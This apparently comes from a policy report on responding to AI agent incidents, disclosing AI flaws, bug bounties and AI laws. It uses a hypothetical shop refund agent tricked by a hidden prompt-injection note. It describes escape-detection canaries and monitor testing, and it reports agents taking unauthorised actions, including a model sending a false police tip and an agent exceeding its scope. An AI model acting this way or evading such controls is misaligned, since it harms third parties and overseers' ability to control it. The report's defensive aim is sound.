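| Human factors | Wrong requests that staff approve | Recording how people and AI influence each other over time |
| Security | Forged notes that reach the agent | Recognising deceptive behaviour |
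| Compliance | Refunds later than the law allows | Keeping track of complicated rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of customers get refunds less often | Defining measures of benefit to people |

Other gaps affect all six categories. Organisations share little information about incidents, and ExecutiveGov adds that they lack widely accepted standards for monitoring tools and qualified specialists. Rao and colleagues leave open how often operators should monitor and how much of it they can automate. They list what practitioners and researchers find difficult, but don't rank the gaps by how much harm they cause.

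The parcel accident shows why more checking is not always enough. If staff had reviewed 200 of that week's 21,000 refunds at random, they would have had about a 28% chance of drawing one of the 34 wrong ones. Even if they had drawn one, the order record would have been marked "returned", and the reviewer would probably have agreed with the agent. To find the error, the reviewer would have needed a second source, such as the courier's tracking data.

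### The October 2026 practices for incident response

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order requires American agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

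The practices concern what the agencies call an SI control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

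Under this definition, none of the shop's three bad weeks included a control incident. An attacker used the hidden note to direct the refunds, the payments after the pause came from earlier instructions, and the shop had told the agent to refund returned parcels. An agent that responded to a payment tool error by issuing unauthorised store credit could fit the definition. The practices therefore cover agents that depart from their task, and the shop needs other procedures for accidents that happen when the agent does what it should.

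The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Operators prepare by limiting access and assuming that agents will find misconfigurations. To detect escapes, they place canaries outside the permitted area, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. They also keep logs out of the agent's reach and test their own monitors by attacking them.

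After an incident, the system should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. Investigators preserve the model, its environment and time-stamped logs, including records of rejected actions. Before a restart, they check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. National Law Review also suggests replaying the incident before restarting to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

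The shop could use the same sequence after a wave of wrong refunds. It would freeze payments, save the emails and logs, correct the scanner codes, and run the old parcel records through the repaired system before switching the agent back on.

### Containment and evidence after an incident

NIST also published a report in November on a workshop it held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. They found that disconnecting the affected computer, the usual response to a break-in, may not stop an agent, because the agent can act through several services and its access rights may remain valid after one machine goes offline. ExecutiveGov reports that participants therefore discussed containing agents through those rights, including by withdrawing credentials. For the refund agent, this means cancelling its payment key as well as stopping its server.

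Operators should know in advance how isolating parts of a system would affect their business. Saul (2026), who leads an incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, advised workshop participants to prepare a decision tree that shows what they can isolate without stopping their business and what they would lose by doing nothing. A shop, for example, might decide that it can suspend refunds for a day but can't close its order database.

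An agent's output varies, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident and need good records from the time it happened. But these records contain customers' emails and other sensitive information, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants saw a conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy. The shop could encrypt the records, limit who can open them and delete them after a fixed period.

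Much of the evidence about an accident may belong to the company's suppliers. The shop has its own emails and payment log, but the model's developer may be the only one who knows whether the model changed on the day of the accident. Participants recommended contracts that give customers access to evidence and require suppliers to report incidents.

NIST is considering two parts for its updated response guidance, one on cybersecurity incidents and one on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part would fit the parcel accident better than the October practices do. NIST has set no deadline for it.

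### The criticism that victims are left out

The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but others can be harmed too. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of those incidents reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time.

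He also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its surrounding software, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access keys that agents use to act in other organisations' systems. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in finding such gaps, but readers can easily confirm this one from the list of layers.

The document tells developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. It doesn't advise those organisations on what to do themselves, including how to find an intrusion that nobody has reported to them.

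Notification can come late. The Mitiga executive cites cases in which Anthropic took 72 days to discover that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one that affected three companies. He warns that organisations that keep logs for 90 days may have deleted the evidence by then. Logs from the day of the incident would have been 18 and six days from deletion in the first two cases, and already deleted in the third. An organisation that keeps its access logs for a year could investigate all three, even if it doesn't use an AI agent itself.

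## Who must test, report and repair, and who checks?

As of December 2026, several laws require AI developers to test their models or report serious incidents, but very few require proof that a repair worked. Developers still do most of the checking themselves. When an outsider reports a flaw, the developer usually decides alone how serious it is and when to act.

### From the finder to the fix

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the people responsible time to repair it before publishing the details. Suppose a security researcher discovers that a hidden note in an email makes the refund agent pay out. In reporting it, she will face problems that mostly don't arise with ordinary software.

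| Step | Ordinary software | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder writes to the software's maker | The finder has to choose between the shop, the model's developer and the maker of the email program |
| Triage (reproducing the flaw and judging how serious it is) | Staff repeat the steps and see the same fault | The note works only some of the time |
| Assignment | The team that wrote the code takes the case | The shop can tighten its limits, but only the developer can change the weights |
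| Repair | A patch corrects the code | A filter or further training lowers the success rate |
| Notice to others | A coordinator warns the makers of products that contain the same code | Other models may obey the same note, but nobody knows which |
| Publication | The finder describes the flaw | The text of the note is already a working attack |

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know the reporting channels existed. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and only three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous. To reproduce a flaw, developers need to know the model's version and whether the reporter used it through a website, an API or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text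 box.

### What bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic's main bug bounty programme covers the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, which researchers can report to a separate email address. A researcher could therefore earn a reward for finding a way to read another customer's conversations, but not for finding a way to make the model explain a weapon.

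OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It pays for prompt injections that make one of the company's agents take a harmful action or leak a user's data, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are again out of scope.

The 50% threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it excludes some attacks that would be profitable. If the refund agent were an OpenAI product, an email that fooled it 72% of the time would qualify, but one that worked 3% of the time would not. A thief who sent the second email 100 times would still have a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

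Developers pay for reports of some jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI runs a private programme for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards, and has doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programmes. A researcher who finds a jailbreak on another subject may have no way to be paid for reporting it.

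### Disagreement over severity

Software companies commonly rate the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, based on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account and what data the flaw exposes. Jailbreaks have no agreed severity scale. The lack of one mattered in June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that Anthropic considered a small danger.

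Anthropic has since been developing a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. According to Quartz (2026), it would rate how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of task that gain covers, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic was right that other models could produce the same exploit, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on capability. A forged refund note would also score low because the thief learns nothing from it, yet one such note cost the shop $1,710. A scale for prompt injection needs to include what the agent can do with its permissions.

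An agreed score would not oblige anyone to act on it. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own repair dates and don't guarantee a response to any particular finding. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, so he has better access than most researchers. In its bounty rules, Anthropic promises an acknowledgement within three business days but sets no deadline for a repair, which is consistent with his account.

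### Flaws that many models share

Several models can have the same weakness because developers use similar data and training methods. In the 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection, for example, attacks that had beaten the strongest model often worked on the others. A company that receives a report of such an attack could warn its competitors, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers do this. The person who found the attack has to fill in a separate form to report it to each company.

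The FLARE-AI system lets someone who finds a flaw write one report and send it to many recipients. It builds on a 2025 argument by Longpre and others for accepting reports of a broad range of flaws from outside researchers, including flaws that don't fit the usual definition of a vulnerability. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports of such material go no further, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. For all other reports, the answers determine which questions follow, and only six fields are compulsory.

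FLARE-AI produces the finished report in a format that other programs can read. If the report names a specific model, the software can suggest the model's developer, security agencies and incident databases as recipients, and the finder chooses among them. FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, which helped improve the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

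Secrecy rules can also slow warnings. Anthropic asks people who find a flaw not to tell third parties about it without its written permission. It does let them report similar flaws to other companies, so someone who finds a shared weakness can still warn the other companies affected.

### Legal risk for researchers

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) notes that leading companies' terms of service prohibit much independent safety research, so researchers who test a model for dangerous answers may lose their accounts or face legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith.

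In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which companies can adopt to authorise such tests. The US Justice Department already has a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but CyberScoop reports that HackerOne had to press the department for guidance on how the policy applies to AI. A company's promise can't bind prosecutors or the owners of other systems that a test happens to reach.

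How well a safe harbour protects researchers also depends on its wording. Anthropic's bounty programme includes one, but Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Gleave warns that such protections may not clearly cover jailbreak research when the programme excludes jailbreaks.

### The dispute over 90 days

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days the customary period between reporting a flaw and publishing it. From 2021, the team gave companies up to 90 days to repair a flaw, then waited another 30 for users to install the patch. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) describes the policy that replaced this in November. The team no longer waits the extra 30 days and will publish on the deadline even if no patch exists. The 90-day period falls to 60 days on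 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

The main argument for shorter periods is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* recounts three cases collected by the security researcher Himanshu Anand. In one, he was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let customers of an online store pay nothing. In another, Linux distributors had agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared a patch together, but outsiders independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours.

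Anand's remaining case concerns attacks made after a patch comes out. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the code before and after the patch. With a language model's help, Anand turned patches for React, a tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* reports that a similar test on Drupal, a program for managing websites, took 51 minutes. The researcher who ran that test estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

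These were experienced people working with openly available code. The Drupal team had prepared before the patch appeared, and a person had to help when the model got stuck. The tests show that an attack within an hour is possible, but not how often criminals manage it. Even so, Project Zero now assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as a patch appears, so it sees little benefit in withholding the details for another month.

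Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is a compromise. For flaws that its models find in other people's software and that it reports from 1 January 2027, the company aims to share details when a patch comes out or after 30 days (45 if the flaw isn't serious), whichever is sooner. It may add 14 days if the maintainers are making progress. Unlike Project Zero, it will generally hold back the full technical details for 30 days after a patch. Anthropic's own bounty rules set no such disclosure deadline for flaws reported to the company.

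Software companies objected that publishing a flaw before a patch exists gives attackers something they can exploit. They also told Project Zero that strict deadlines could make them repair its findings before more dangerous flaws. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects overworked maintainers to "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that, of the bugs her team reported to volunteer projects in 2026, all but one were repaired within 30 days and the other was repaired in 31.

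Anthropic's figures are much less encouraging. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 (12%). The two results may differ because Project Zero sends fewer reports and checks them carefully, while Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check. Many of Anthropic's reports are also recent, so the 12% will probably rise. Still, volunteers may not be able to keep up with repairs when they receive many more reports.

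Both policies are for ordinary software and would apply differently to a model's flaws. New weights don't reveal the flaw they repair as clearly as a patch does, because nobody can read the difference line by line. But anyone can copy a published jailbreak and use it without further work. Project Zero's decision to publish whether or not a flaw is fixed would suit models quite well, because if a repair lowers an attack's success rate from 20% to 3%, the finder and the developer could argue for months about whether the flaw is fixed.

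Operators can reduce the risk before a permanent repair is ready, for example by lowering the refund agent's payment limit. SC Media recommends distinguishing systems that are "unpatched and exposed" from those that are "unpatched and mitigated", and measuring how long it takes to reduce the risk.

Some governments also set deadlines for operators. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* reports that India's national response team expects organisations to patch internet-facing flaws within 12 hours if attackers are already exploiting them. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners warns that such a deadline could encourage rushed fixes. An organisation that installed a new model to meet the deadline might have no time to check whether old attacks had started working again.

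### What the law requires

The main binding rules differ in whom they cover and what they ask for.

| Law | Testing | Repair | Proof that the repair worked | Report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Only through a new assessment after a substantial change | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes, including attacks | Duty to reduce the risks | No separate duty | Serious incidents, without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
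| EU Cyber Resilience Act | From December 2027 | From December 2027 | No separate duty | First warning within 24 hours | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| California's frontier AI law | Duty to publish and follow a testing plan | No separate duty | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's frontier AI law | Duty to publish and follow a testing plan | No separate duty | No | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
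| China's rules for generative AI | Assessment before many public launches | Yes, for illegal content | No | Yes, with no fixed number of days | Suspension of the service |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, including against data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. For most of the listed uses, providers may assess their own compliance.

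The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, but a tool for choosing job applicants is. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine a company that builds such a tool on another company's model. The tool's builder is responsible for the finished system's compliance, although only the model's developer may have some of the necessary evidence. A shop that built such a tool on its rented model could test the tool's answers, but it would have to ask the developer how the model was trained.

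Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. They must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents together with possible corrective measures. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

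The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. From 11 December 2027, they must also test their products and repair vulnerabilities. The law generally does not cover a service that runs only on a company's own servers, like the refund agent, unless the service is part of a product.

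California and New York regulate developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and impose the main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's follows on 1 January 2027. Developers must publish and follow their own plans for assessing catastrophic risks, so the quality of the tests depends largely on those plans. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million.

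China's binding rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, go further on repair. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. However, Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify control over politically sensitive content as the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far, and a fraudulent refund contains no such content.

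TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers more of the risks of AI escaping control and recommends circuit breakers for extreme situations, but it is not binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

Chinese rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, and generally bar people who find vulnerabilities from publishing details before a fix is available. A researcher in China who followed Project Zero's new policy could therefore break the law.

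### The late notice to Australia

OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California's reporting limit is 15 days and New York's is 72 hours, but neither law would necessarily have made the notice faster. California's definition of a reportable incident focuses on catastrophic risks and on events that kill or injure people, so it may not cover an AI agent reaching a foreign agency's website. Even if it did, the report would go to the state's own authorities rather than to the agency.

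Delays like this consist of the time a developer takes to discover an incident and the time it then takes to tell those affected. Most legal deadlines start only once the developer knows about the incident, so they don't shorten the time to discovery. For the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a 24-hour deadline would have started only on day 72. To shorten both, a law would also have to require developers to review their agents' logs within a set time.

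The American agencies' voluntary practices of October 2026 tell developers to notify those affected. A binding version could require an early notice stating only the date, the affected system and how the agent gained access, with an explanation to follow. With such a notice, Australia could have searched its own logs while OpenAI was still investigating.

### Who checks the developer

Four kinds of checker can test a model or review a developer's claims about it. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for a long time.

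| Checker | Usual access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | A bad result can delay its own product |
| A paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The developer chooses and pays the auditor |
| An embedded evaluator | Internal systems and staff | The company can withdraw access, and the evaluator may grow close to its staff |
| A government institute | Often whatever the developer agrees to share | It may have no power to stop a release |

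Developers know their systems best and can test them first, but an outsider may think of a different test. For example, OpenAI found no cases of GPT-6 Astra exceeding its scope in one setting, but the UK AI Security Institute found that it did so in another.

Paid auditors can run such tests, but their income depends on the company they judge. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied this problem among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally hired its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI audits could use the same arrangement, although months of attacks on a model are harder to repeat than a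 pollution measurement.

An embedded evaluator could watch a developer handle a flaw from the first report to the repair, which an annual auditor would miss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the 1970s and moves them between sites so that they stay independent. Those inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers. An evaluator who is there only by the company's agreement has to rely on its goodwill and may be unable to publish what they see.

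The UK AI Security Institute doesn't depend on developers for income, and some developers have given it unreleased models and internal documents. However, it can't forbid a release. Government testers' work also needs checking, as the institute's incident in July 2026 showed.

### Voluntary promises and safety cases

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that breaks its terms faces criticism but no legal penalty. Supporters of such agreements usually argue that they are faster than legislation. A company's promise can take effect the day it signs, whereas the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and the first duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. But the company can abandon its promise just as quickly when a competitor gets ahead.

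In the same month, OpenAI proposed that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain already have to produce them. The developer starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. The developer also has to explain why the test results are sufficient, rather than only list them.

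The shop could claim that a thief can take no more than $200 a day through one customer account. It would then have to show that the payment service rejects anything above the limit, that no email can change the limit, and that no other tool can move money. To show the first, it could submit the code and the results of requests sent directly to the service. If engineers repaired the service, they would have to replace that evidence, so a safety case can require proof of repair, which most laws do not.

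A reviewer might then ask what happens if the thief opens ten accounts. The claim would still be true, but the shop could lose $2,000 a day. A sound argument can support a claim that is too narrow to protect the shop, and the developer has a reason to choose claims that are easy to defend.

Safety cases can also become paperwork that justifies a decision someone has already made. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. The value of OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether the reviewers can run their own tests and stop a release when the argument fails.
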